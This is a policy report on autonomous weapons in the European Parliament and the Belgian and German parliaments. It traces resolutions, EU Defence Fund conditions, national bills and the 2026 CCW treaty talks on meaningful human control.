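# Autonomous weapons in the European Parliament and in national parliaments in Europe

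## What are autonomous weapons, and what can a parliament do about them?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Official texts often use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS), and campaigners use "killer robots". Countries are already developing and using such weapons, as The Express Tribune reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

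The European Parliament and national parliaments in Europe have both debated autonomous weapons. The European Parliament, which voters in all 27 EU countries elect directly, called for an international ban in September 2018. Belgium's parliament took up the question the same year. The two kinds of parliament have very different powers, but neither can create an international ban alone, since that requires a treaty between states. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and in November 2026 they again stopped short of agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

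### One weapon, two ways of choosing a target

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area, then dives onto a target, destroying itself. An army might launch one over a road to stop a column of tanks.

In one version, the camera sends pictures to an operator some kilometres away. The software may draw a box around anything that looks like a tank. The operator checks that the picture shows a tank and not a farm vehicle, and the munition dives only after she confirms. If she does nothing, it keeps circling until it runs out of power.

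Changing one setting turns the same aircraft, with the same camera and warhead, into an autonomous weapon. Before launch, the operator enters an area, a time limit and a type of target. The software then compares what the camera picks up with stored patterns, and the munition dives onto the first match that is good enough. Unlike in the version with the confirming operator, nobody looks at the particular target before the explosion.

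So the same product can fall on either side of the line, which makes it hard to legislate. A ban has to describe a function or a way of using the weapon, rather than an object as a landmine ban does, and an inspector may not be able to see either from the outside. Armies also have a practical reason to cross the line, because an enemy can jam the radio link that an operator needs to confirm a target, and a munition that picks its own target doesn't need that link.

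The government experts who meet in Geneva have drafted a similar definition. The December 2025 version of their working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Read literally, "can" would cover a munition that has both settings even while its operator leaves it on the safer one. The experts agreed to this wording provisionally, on the understanding that no part of the text had consensus until the whole text did.

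### Meaningful human control

Many supporters of a ban would still let armies use some software in their weapons. They demand "meaningful human control", meaning that a human must keep real control over selecting and attacking targets. The phrase has no agreed legal definition, which matters in hard cases.

People who all favour meaningful human control will disagree about which of two cases has it. In the first, the operator of the loitering munition has to confirm every target, but the software sends her a new one every few seconds and she has stopped refusing any. In the second, a commander sends the munition over a stretch of desert for ten minutes, knowing that only enemy tanks are there, and lets the software choose among them. Only the operator formally approves each attack, but the commander may well have a better idea of what the weapon will hit.

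This makes the phrase very useful for winning votes. A member of parliament who wants to end all targeting by software can vote for a text against weapons "without meaningful human control" because she thinks that control means a human decision about each target. A colleague who wants his country's army to buy such systems can vote for the same text because he thinks a commander who limits the area, the time and the type of target has enough control. Both are being honest, but they have agreed on very little. A government that receives their text can reply, with some justification, that it already complies.

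Vague standards still have some merit. The laws of war already forbid attacks that would cause "excessive" harm to civilians, without setting a numerical limit. Over time, lawyers, courts and military manuals establish what such words mean. But that process needs a binding rule to start from, and most parliamentary texts on autonomous weapons aren't binding.

Diplomats in Geneva use a rival phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (CAHJC). The chair of the expert group wrote a background paper on it, which is in *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a collection by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. The newer phrase is, if anything, more flexible, because "context-appropriate" lets the required amount of control vary with the circumstances. At consultations in January 2026, one delegation wanted to prohibit systems that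 don't allow for "meaningful human control or CAHJC", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Both terms were in use by then, with no agreed account of how they differed.

### Resolutions, laws and common positions

A resolution is a text in which a parliament states a view or makes a request to a government or an institution. It isn't a law. If a parliament resolves by a large majority that autonomous weapons "must be banned", manufacturers can go on building them, the army can go on buying them, and prosecutors have no new offence to charge. Ministers learn what the majority thinks, and they may or may not act on it.

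The parliament can pass a law that makes it a crime to produce, own or sell the weapon. A common position is a single foreign-policy line that binds EU member states, for instance on what they should seek in treaty talks. Their governments adopt it in the Council, where ministers meet, and as a rule all must agree. The European Parliament can urge the governments to adopt one but has no vote on it.

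Defence policy belongs to the member states, so the European Parliament can't order an army to give up a weapon, stop a national purchase or instruct the diplomats whom governments send to Geneva. It can pass resolutions on any subject, which is one reason it has passed so many.

The European Parliament's only binding power here concerns EU spending. When the EU funds defence research and development from its own budget, the Parliament and the Council write the rules together, and the Parliament can refuse to agree unless certain conditions are included. It obtained a condition on autonomous weapons in the rules of the European Defence Fund, the EU's programme for such spending. Such a condition is legally binding, and a company that doesn't meet it doesn't get the grant. But it applies only to EU money, so a member state can still pay for the same weapon from its national budget.

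National parliaments have more powers than the European Parliament. They can pass a criminal ban that applies in their own country. They vote on the defence budget, and some also approve individual large purchases, so they can refuse a loitering munition or agree to it only if an operator has to confirm each target. They can also question the foreign minister about what the country's diplomats are saying in Geneva and pass a motion telling them to change position. The minister has reason to listen because, in most systems, parliament can bring the government down.

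In most European countries the government depends on a majority in parliament, and that majority seldom wants to embarrass its own ministers, which limits how often national parliaments use these powers. Many national texts on autonomous weapons are therefore also resolutions, with no more legal force than the European Parliament's. Unlike the European Parliament, however, a national parliament sends its resolutions to a government that is accountable to it.

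Even a strict national law applies only to the country that passes it. A Belgian ban, for example, would not stop Russia's army from using autonomous weapons. Supporters of a ban have always known this, which is why so many parliamentary texts end with a call for a treaty.

### Where the treaty talks stand

The CCW is a framework convention from 1980, to which states add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict. It has five protocols so far, including one on blinding laser weapons, as Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. A CCW treaty on autonomous weapons would be another protocol. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

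In 2016 they set up the group of experts that has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told it to work out "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An "instrument" may be a treaty or a non-binding declaration, so the wording allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to keep working on the same draft.

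Support for negotiations grew quickly in 2026. At the start of the experts' session in March, over 40 states wanted to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A group of African states then joined them, and by the end of that week the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) counted over 70. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, also put the number at over 70, including 66 members of the CCW. According to a UN transcript, the experts' chair told a preparatory meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September.

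The CCW's Review Conference, due in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, was to decide what to do with it. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a protocol. They wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft before the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, saw broad political support for international controls and pointed to a UN resolution that 163 countries had voted for on 29 October. Such a vote commits a government to much less than a treaty would.

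The EU is only an observer at these conferences and has no vote. Shortly before the opening, diplomats expected Russia to contest even the practice of letting observers speak, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks*. A resolution of the European Parliament can therefore affect a vote in Geneva only by persuading national governments, whereas the Irish or the Austrian parliament can directly address a minister whose diplomats take part.

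Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Most of the drafting then took place behind closed doors. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the only detailed account of it, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. According to Løvold, a clear majority early in the week backed a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

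The majority gave up more overnight from Friday to Saturday. At about two in the morning the draft text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which already left open whether the result would bind anyone. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three both expressions had gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

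The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed in Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026) that some countries opposed the word "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" in its place. The report doesn't name those countries, and the claim that Russia was the one to refuse the word rests on Løvold's account. There is little doubt, however, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules in general. The AFP news agency named all three in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

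AFP put the number of countries in favour of binding rules at around 100. The Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 halfway through the conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Not all 98 were necessarily among the CCW's 128 members, since the campaign's August figure included a few states outside the CCW and this one may too. Supporters were still a large majority, but this made no difference because decisions required consensus.

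States now have until 2028 to draft an instrument whose content and legal force are both undecided. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed this as "a significant step forward", in a statement that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Switzerland had chaired the conference, which may partly explain the praise. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered-down. The ministry is right that a protocol is still possible and that there is now a date. But Russia and the United States can each block it again at the end, and the new wording gives them no reason not to.

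Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Governments have done this before, with the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined either one. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would bind only the countries that ratified it, and in most of Europe ratifying such a treaty requires a vote in the national parliament.

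## What has the European Parliament asked for since 2014, and what came of it?

The European Parliament first called for a ban on autonomous weapons in a resolution that was mostly about drones with human pilots. Lethal drone strikes abroad had increased steeply over the previous decade and killed an unknown number of civilians. On 27 February 2014 members voted 534 to 49, with 10 abstentions, to condemn such strikes outside declared wars. The Parliament's official summary, *Resolution on the use of armed drones* (2014), lists five groups that tabled the text, from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) to the left-wing GUE/NGL.

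Members asked the EU's foreign policy chief, the member states and the Council for six things, including a ban on "fully autonomous weapons which enable strikes to be carried out without human intervention". Stop Killer Robots believed this was the Parliament's first call for such a ban, and Belgian members of parliament later cited it. Despite the 90% majority, the call committed nobody to very much. It didn't mention a treaty or set a date, and it left open what counts as intervention. An operator who enters an area and a type of target before launch has arguably intervened.

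Members also asked the Commission to keep them informed about EU funding for drone research. This was a side issue in 2014, but it became much more important once the EU began funding weapons development itself.

Parliament next asked for specific steps on 5 July 2018, in a recommendation to the Council about the coming session of the UN General Assembly. Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe* records that members wanted urgent negotiations on an international ban on weapons "that lack human control over the use of force", and wanted the Council to adopt a common position. The recommendation passed by 390 votes to 103, with 110 abstentions. The majority was much weaker than in 2014, but the text dealt with the UN's whole agenda, so the vote is weak evidence of members' views on autonomous weapons.

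### The resolution of September 2018

The Greens wanted a debate and a vote on autonomous weapons alone. According to the Greens/EFA website, the group pressed the other groups for months before they agreed. On 5 September 2018 the Greens and the EPP each tabled a draft, and the two drafts had little in common.

In the Greens' draft resolution, *Ontwerpresolutie over autonome wapensystemen*, Bütikofer, Valero and colleagues (2018) asked governments to work for an international ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human intervention. They also asked for an urgent common position before the CCW's annual meeting that November.

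The EPP's draft, *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (Gahler, Preda and colleagues, 2018), did not call for a ban. It asked for a common position with provisions on meaningful human control, but its definitions would have left that position with almost no effect. A weapon counted as autonomous only if its designers had specifically built it to change its own logic, disregard its original task and modify its rules of engagement. An army seems unlikely to order such a weapon. A loitering munition that dives onto the first tank matching a stored pattern would have fallen outside the definition, because it does none of these things. The draft treated human control as meaningful as long as an operator could change the weapon's task or call off an attack. The EPP also warned that Europe could lose its technological edge if it adopted "too many self-imposed restrictions" and other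 powers ignored similar rules.

Six groups then agreed on a joint text: the EPP, the Greens, the social democrats, the liberals, GUE/NGL and the Eurosceptic EFDD. It mostly follows the Greens on what to ban and the EPP on what to leave alone. According to the official summary, *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), it covers weapons "without meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets". This wording refers to individual targets, and when a commander sets only an area and a type of target, such as tanks, the software chooses the individual target. On the most natural reading, the text therefore covers the loitering munition in its autonomous setting, although a government could still argue about what "meaningful" means.

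The joint text took from the EPP's draft an exclusion for weapons that defend an army's own forces, equipment or population against fast threats such as incoming missiles. Without it, members would have been asking navies to give up ship guns that fire at missiles faster than any operator can react. The joint text also contains the EPP's assurance that EU forces operated no lethal autonomous weapons at the time. That is hard to reconcile with another passage, which counts "missiles capable of selective targeting" among such weapons. Governments could therefore conclude from the text either that the problem already existed or that it was still entirely in the future.

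Members debated the subject on 11 September. Psaledakis (2018), reporting for Euronews, writes that some members feared legislation would hold back AI for everyday use, and some feared for Europe's security if it gave up these weapons while other countries kept them. The joint text asked for a treaty, and the security concern is a much weaker argument against a treaty that also binds those countries than against a European ban.

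*EU lawmakers call for global ban on killer robots* (The Japan Times, 2018) reported the answer of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, that the debate was not about science fiction, though it might look that way. According to *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* (2018), from her diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU's position was that international law applies to all weapons, that humans must make the decisions about lethal force and remain accountable for them, that the CCW is the right forum, and that policy must not hamper civilian research. Mogherini also intended to raise the subject with EU defence ministers.

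The next day the Parliament adopted the resolution by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. Members called for negotiations on "a legally binding instrument prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018). They also gave governments about ten weeks to agree on a common position. On its page, the EEAS describes its four points as "reflected in" the resolution, which overstates how closely the two match. Both include the points about human control and international law, but the EEAS's list contains neither a ban nor a treaty, which were the Parliament's main demands.

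### Military AI in 2021

On 20 January 2021 the Parliament addressed autonomous weapons again in a resolution on AI and international law. The rapporteur, the member responsible for drafting it, was Gilles Lebreton, a French member of the far-right Identity and Democracy group. The resolution passed by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. That meant 53% of those taking part voted in favour, down from 82% in 2018.

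Much of the text is about courts, hospitals, facial recognition, social scoring and self-driving vehicles, according to the official summary, *Artificial intelligence* (2021). A member could have voted against it over any of these and still wanted autonomous weapons outlawed, so the vote doesn't show that support for a ban had collapsed.

Members who wanted a complete ban also had reason to find the text too weak. In it, the Parliament repeated its demands of 2018 and insisted on a ban on "killer robots", but also set conditions for using lethal autonomous weapons. Armies should use them only as a last resort, and they would be lawful only under strict human control. By the Parliament's own definition of 2018, however, a weapon under meaningful human control isn't a lethal autonomous weapon. So either the conditions apply to nothing, or the Parliament had widened the term without saying so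 and was now prepared to accept some of the weapons it covered.

The standard of control had also shifted. Members wanted a human to be able to correct, halt or disable any AI system, military or civilian, at all times. This is close to what the EPP had proposed in 2018. An operator who can abort the munition's dive meets that standard, even if she never approved the target and may have only a few seconds to notice that the supposed tank is a farm vehicle.

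In its 2021 resolution, Parliament went further than in its earlier ones in one respect, by asking for a common European legal framework for AI that would include military use. French parliamentarians later cited this resolution together with the one from 2018.

### From prohibition to drones

By January 2026, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had lasted almost four years, and two European elections had changed the Parliament's membership since 2018. That month, members adopted two long resolutions on defence within two days. Neither calls for a treaty, a ban or a common position on autonomous weapons, or lists the 2018 resolution among the texts it builds on.

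The annual report on defence policy, *Implementation of the common security and defence policy* (2026), which members adopted on 21 January, contains nothing about human control over weapons. Paragraph 30 was an obvious place for it, since members there regretted the weakening of arms control and demanded a much stronger EU role, particularly on weapons of mass destruction. Members were still interested in regulating some newer weapons, as they asked elsewhere for better rules on anti-satellite weapons. But the report lists AI among the military capabilities that Europe needs to develop, and "unmanned and autonomous systems" among the Ukrainian innovations from which European armies should learn.

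The resolution of 22 January, *Drones and new systems of warfare* (2026), deals with the subject directly. Most of its 327 paragraphs are about getting more drones, and defences against them, to European armies faster. Members wanted "swarm autonomy" built into Europe's defence industry, and secure ranges where operators could train in "autonomous targeting". They cited Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack in which, by their account, drones autonomously identified and engaged military targets, in a paragraph urging the Commission to promote AI for European drones.

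Some of the language is less alarming than it looks. Members also recommended "drone strike teams with autonomous decision cycles". This probably means that soldiers could make decisions without waiting for headquarters, since the preceding paragraph of the members' text praises Ukraine for giving small units control of drones. A drone that navigates by itself when an enemy jams its signal doesn't necessarily choose its own target. Members backed guiding drones by wire to protect against jamming, and the wire would let an operator keep the final decision.

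In paragraph 179 they also warned of fully autonomous swarms and targeted assassinations, and in paragraph 180 they asked member states to apply "a human-in-the-loop principle to ensure meaningful human control over lethal force". A human in the loop usually means that someone must approve an attack before the weapon carries it out, while a human "on the loop" can only step in to stop it. Read literally, this is a stricter standard than the off switch of 2021. It is also hard to reconcile with the praise for Spiderweb three paragraphs earlier, if the drones there did engage targets on their own.

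The Parliament's emphasis has clearly moved from prohibition to capability, though it hasn't withdrawn its earlier demands and still expects European armies to keep humans in control. In 2026 members kept the restriction on European armies but left out the treaty. This is odd because the treaty was the Parliament's answer in 2018 to critics who feared that Europe would restrict itself while its rivals did not.

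### Strings attached to EU money

The Parliament had its greatest success with the EU budget. On 13 March 2018 it adopted a negotiating position on a new programme for developing defence products, the forerunner of the European Defence Fund. Bütikofer and colleagues listed this among the times the Parliament had pressed for a ban on autonomous weapons, citing the article on which projects could receive money. In the September resolution, members said they were willing to take a similar position on the Fund. The Greens said more bluntly, in a statement carried by EU Reporter's *European Parliament to call for a ban on #KillerRobots* (2018), that none of the Fund's money should go into researching and developing killer robots.

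Regulation 2021/697, which set up the Fund in April 2021, contains such a rule. Article 10 bars the Fund from supporting the development of "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage targets "when carrying out strikes against humans". The Fund may still pay for early warning systems and for countermeasures for defensive purposes.

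The Parliament had said in advance what it wanted, and the Council could not adopt the regulation without the Parliament's agreement. The Parliament's influence is therefore more plausible here than anywhere else, although the governments also had to accept the rule. They may have done so more readily because it is fairly narrow.

The developer of a loitering munition with both autonomous and human-controlled settings can argue that Article 10 doesn't apply because the weapon offers the possibility of human control, even if the army that buys it always uses the autonomous setting. The experts' draft in Geneva takes the opposite approach and would cover the weapon. Article 10 is also limited to strikes against humans, so it doesn't cover a drone that destroys parked, empty aircraft. It doesn't make clear whether an attack on a crewed tank is a strike against the people inside.

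In 2026 the Parliament wanted the same Fund to finance research into "AI autonomy" for drones. It also declared that money for developing and producing drones should depend "exclusively" on efficiency, security, resilience and operational performance. This passage comes under a heading about environmental and social criteria, so members may only have wanted to exempt drone makers from those. But read literally, it also rules out a condition on human control. A resolution can't amend a regulation, so Article 10 still applies. The passage would matter more if the Parliament took the same position when it next negotiates the rules for EU defence spending.

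### No common position, and no AI law for armies

There is no sign that the Council ever adopted the common position. An EU representative spoke for all the member states when the CCW met in November 2018, the deadline the Parliament had set, as EEAS's *EU Statement* (2018) records. But such a statement contains only what all the governments can already accept, and it doesn't oblige any of them to work for a ban. The Parliament was still referring to its request in January 2021, but had stopped mentioning it by 2026.

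The governments were unlikely to agree within ten weeks because their positions were too far apart. Stop Killer Robots surveyed those positions in September 2018. Austria wanted to negotiate a binding instrument. France and Germany proposed a political declaration, which Germany regarded as a step towards new law and France as the final outcome. Italy wanted to study the potential benefits of more autonomy in weapons and thought that existing rules could deal with the concerns.

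EU governments were still divided six years later. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania were among those abstaining, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). These five EU governments, all on the side of Europe most exposed to Russia, would not join the others even in a non-binding vote, though abstaining at the UN is not the same as vetoing an EU position.

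The Parliament also asked for a legal framework that covered military AI, and did not get one. It negotiated the EU AI Act, a binding law about AI in general, with the Council and had a vote on it. But the Act, in force since 2024, exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company operates them. A company that sells the same image-recognition software to a police force and an army has to follow the Act for the police version but not for a purely military one.

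The Act's preamble justifies the exemption partly by the member states' responsibility for national security. It also describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. For autonomous weapons, that means the talks in Geneva, where governments agreed in November 2026 to "elaborate" an instrument that might not be legally binding.

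## What happened to proposals for a ban in the Belgian and German parliaments?

Belgium's Chamber of Representatives, the lower house of the federal parliament, voted on autonomous weapons on 19 July 2018, almost two months before the European Parliament adopted its best-known resolution on them. Germany's Bundestag debated them in January 2020. In both countries, parties that said they wanted a worldwide ban later voted against binding their own country before such a ban existed.

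### The Belgian resolution of 2018

In December 2016, two Green members had already proposed banning research on fully autonomous weapons, as well as their production, sale and use, before any army had them (Hellings and De Vriendt, 2016, *Proposition de résolution relative à l’interdiction de la recherche, la production*). They were also concerned about police use, since a government could use such weapons to put down peaceful protests. They cited the European Parliament's 2014 resolution as a call for a ban.

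The Chamber's defence committee held a hearing on fully autonomous weapons on 6 December 2017 and one on drones in March 2018. The resolution that followed had a different main author, Peter Buysrogge of the Flemish nationalist party N-VA. In the Chambre des représentants de Belgique's *Résolution visant à interdire l’utilisation, par la Défense belge, de robots tueurs* (2018), members asked the federal government to do four things:

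1. take part in the UN and CCW working groups, to help agree on an international definition of killer robots and on which weapons it will cover;
2. campaign with like-minded countries for a worldwide ban on the use of fully automated killer robots and armed drones;
3. make sure that the Belgian armed forces never use killer robots in military operations;
4. support the development and use of robot technology for civilian purposes.

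All four points are only requests to the government, so the vote did not ban autonomous weapons in Belgium, although some reports have said it did. Members also left out research, production and trade, which Hellings and De Vriendt had wanted to stop.

The third point is the strictest, but members didn't define killer robots in the text and left the definition to the talks mentioned in the first point. A defence minister who bought a loitering munition with an autonomous setting could therefore argue that nobody had yet decided whether it counted as a killer robot.

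The second point differs slightly in meaning between the Dutch and French versions. In the Dutch, "fully automated" comes before "killer robots", so a reader can take the point as a call to ban all armed drones, including those with a human pilot on the ground. In the French, the words come after "armed drones" and limit the ban to automated ones. The title also mentions armed drones, but the third point doesn't, so members never asked the Belgian army to do without them.

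Members listed the European Parliament's resolution of February 2014 among their reasons, but quoted only its second point, on bringing armed drones into European and international arms control. They didn't mention its call to ban fully autonomous weapons, although that was much closer to their subject and the two Greens had cited it. They also didn't mention the European Parliament's recommendation of 5 July 2018, which may have come too late. They put more emphasis on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, in which Belgium had played a leading part.

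The Chamber adopted the resolution by 126 votes to 0, with 12 abstentions. De Kamer's roll call (*Voorstel van resolutie om de inzet van "killer robots" en gewapende drones*) shows that the abstainers came from both ends of the political spectrum and included two Greens, Hellings and De Vriendt. The two may have found the text too weak, but the roll call does not record their reasons, and most other Greens voted in favour.

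### Three attempts at a law

Passing a law was much harder. The defence committee rejected a first bill before the 2019 election. Buysrogge reminded his colleagues of this five years later, according to the report on the second bill by the committee's rapporteur, Annick Ponthier of the far-right Vlaams Belang (Ponthier (2024), in *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 8 juin 2006*).

Kris Verduyckt, a Flemish social democrat from the party Vooruit, was the main author of that second bill. He wanted to add autonomous weapons to the list of prohibited weapons in Belgium's weapons act of 2006, alongside landmines and cluster munitions. The committee discussed the bill at seven meetings between May 2021 and April 2024.

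At a hearing in November 2021, Frédéric Casier and Laura De Grève of the Belgian Red Cross said they were worried that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The laws of war often depend on these details. A soldier who is surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and people surrender in different ways. A house can become a military target when soldiers use it and stop being one when they leave. Someone therefore has to keep checking the target between the decision to attack and the attack itself, and call off the attack if necessary. The Red Cross doubted that anyone could program a machine to do this.

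Their definition covered missile defences as well as loitering munitions, which made it harder to win support for a law. Verduyckt insisted that his bill was only about offensive weapons aimed at people. Buysrogge replied that offensive and defensive weapons are often very hard to tell apart, and that a law might hold back automatic air defence, which he considered essential for saving lives.

Buysrogge had a point, because an army can use the same loitering munition to invade a country or to stop an invasion. Hendrik Bogaert of the Christian democratic cd&v, who supported the bill, suggested distinguishing between weapons aimed at objects and weapons aimed at people. That distinction works well for a system that shoots down missiles, but it leaves unclear how to classify attacks on crewed tanks, as do the rules of the European Defence Fund.

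Buysrogge wanted Belgium to lead the campaign for an international ban, as in his 2018 resolution, without passing a national ban. Verduyckt called this contradictory. It isn't strictly contradictory, because a treaty would bind other countries too. But Verduyckt's complaint was understandable, because Belgium had banned other weapons early in the hope that more countries would follow, and he wanted it to do the same again.

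On 17 April 2024 the committee adopted the bill's articles at first reading, by majorities such as 9 to 4. This was the closest Belgium had come to a binding ban. Darya Safai, also of N-VA, then asked for a second reading, as the Chamber's rules allow. With a national election due in June, her request was enough to stop the bill.

The Greens Staf Aerts and Rajae Maouane reintroduced the proposal after the election, and the committee took it up in October 2024. The arguments had become blunter, according to Ponthier's *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 8 juin 2006* (2025). Theo Francken of N-VA, who became defence minister in February 2025, argued that Ukraine needed such weapons to win the war and that Russia, China, North Korea and Iran showed no restraint in using them. He also said the Belgian arms maker FN Herstal was already fully involved in the field. Ponthier argued that a Belgian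 ban would only encourage hostile states to build more of these weapons and exploit their advantage. She also thought that AI could be more accurate than soldiers, and that whoever set a weapon's parameters would remain responsible for what it did.

Aerts asked whether his opponents would reason the same way if Russia used chemical or biological weapons. Christophe Lacroix, a French-speaking socialist, cited the bans on landmines and cluster munitions as proof that a small country can lead.

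The comparison with chemical weapons is weaker than it sounds, because nearly every state has signed a treaty banning them, and opponents of the ban complained that autonomous weapons had no such treaty. The landmine precedent is better, since Belgium and others did help to create a norm against landmines. But it shows that an early ban can help diplomacy, and Francken was worried about the battlefield. His argument about Ukraine also had a gap, because a Belgian law would stop Belgium from making or supplying autonomous weapons but wouldn't stop Ukraine from using them.

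Other members took a middle position, objecting to both the weapons and the bill. Nawal Farih of cd&v said her party naturally opposed weapons that find and kill people without human intervention. But she argued that a national ban wouldn't stop other countries and that Belgium shouldn't put itself in a weaker position. She wanted Belgium to take the lead in seeking a binding worldwide ban instead.

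Aerts tried to answer the critics with a definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (a body separate from the EU and its Parliament) had also adopted. He also quoted written advice from the head of Belgium's armed forces, who said he was "in that sense" in favour of a ban, wording that suggests his support was conditional.

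On 26 March 2025 the committee nevertheless rejected all three operative articles by 12 votes to 4. Members unanimously approved Article 1, which only states the bill's constitutional basis. Aerts asked the governing parties several times to explain their vote, but they didn't answer.

The election probably contributed more to the reversal than the war in Ukraine, which was already in its third year when the committee approved almost the same bill in April 2024. The Greens and the French-speaking socialists dropped from six of the committee's 17 seats to three, and N-VA went from opposition to leading the government. Vooruit joined that government. Its member Alain Yzermans had still spoken in favour of the bill in the autumn of 2024, while warning against naivety.

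There is no list of who voted how in March 2025, but N-VA, Vlaams Belang, the liberals, the centrist Les Engagés and cd&v had only 11 seats between them. The twelfth vote against the bill must have come from Vooruit or from an opposition party on the left, and Vooruit is by far the more likely. If so, Vooruit helped to defeat what was essentially its own bill.

### Armed drones with a human in control

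While the third bill was pending, the same committee dealt with a resolution to arm Belgium's drones, including four large SkyGuardian aircraft that the army had ordered for reconnaissance. Its main author was again Buysrogge, who in 2018 had signed a resolution whose title included a ban on armed drones. He explained that the security situation had changed fundamentally.

Vooruit had also changed its mind, according to *Proposition de résolution visant à armer les capacités UAS de la Défense* (Ponthier, 2025). In late 2022 it had firmly opposed arming drones, but Axel Weydts now said that, as long as humans stayed in control, it would be irresponsible to lag behind allies and enemies. Buysrogge and members of other parties added passages on human control and humanitarian law, and asked the armed forces to write a doctrine for using the drones. On 22 January 2025 the committee adopted the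 resolution by 11 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions.

The only vote against came from the far-left PVDA-PTB. One of its members, Robin Tonniau, objected to the cost, almost €226 million for the four aircraft alone, and warned that armed drones make it easier to resort to violence.

Kjell Vander Elst, a Flemish liberal, said that a drone under human control has nothing to do with autonomous weapons. That is true of a SkyGuardian whose crew decides on every strike, but less obviously true of a small drone that can also choose its own target. Members could have settled that case by adopting Aerts's amendment, which would have prohibited fully autonomous weapons. The committee had asked for human control, but it rejected the amendment by 12 votes to 3. Some members may have opposed it because it also replaced other wording in the resolution.

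Internationally, Belgium has done what the Chamber asked in 2018, most recently when it joined six other states in proposing a protocol in October 2026. The resolution may have contributed, but Belgium might have taken the same position without it, since it had campaigned against landmines and cluster munitions long before 2018.

### German promises and the Greens' motions

In Germany, the Christian democratic CDU and CSU and the social democratic SPD governed together for most of the 2010s. Their coalition agreements of 2013 and 2018 said they wanted an "Ächtung" of autonomous weapons, which can mean either a legal prohibition or condemnation. A coalition agreement is a political contract between parties, not a law, and the opposition can't enforce it.

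The Greens, then in opposition, tried to hold the government to it. Their first motion, in November 2018, came two months after the European Parliament's resolution and was about the European Defence Fund. In *Keine Förderung Letaler Autonomer Waffensysteme durch den Europäischen Verteidigungsfonds*, Keul, Bause and colleagues (2018) noted that the draft rules only barred the Fund from supporting weapons that break international law. No treaty prohibited autonomous weapons, so this would have excluded very little.

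The Greens wanted the German government to press in the Council for wording that the European Parliament had proposed for the Fund's forerunner. This wording would have barred funding for fully autonomous weapons that enable attacks without human control. It was broader than the rule the EU eventually adopted, which applies only to strikes against humans. The Greens described support for the European Parliament's resolution as the core of their motion. By June 2019 they could report that the EU negotiators had agreed on an exclusion, so the motion had largely lost its purpose before the plenary debated it.

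The Greens' second motion, *Für einen VN-Verbotsvertrag* (Keul, Brugger and colleagues, 2019), was more ambitious. It asked the government to support a ban explicitly and to demand negotiations on a binding treaty. Until a treaty existed, Germany was to stop developing and buying autonomous weapons and to persuade other EU states to do the same. The government was also to work for a common position in the Council, as the European Parliament had asked. The Greens cited the European Parliament again, this time as one of many supporters of a ban. Others included 28 states and the BDI, the federation of German industry, which also represents arms manufacturers.

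They accused the government of saying one thing at home and another in Geneva, where Germany and France were proposing only a non-binding political declaration.

In November 2019, before the plenary debate, the Bundestag's subcommittee on arms control held a public session on lethal autonomous weapons. In a written statement for the session, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“* (2019), the physicist Jürgen Altmann criticised the international talks for paying too little attention to military stability.

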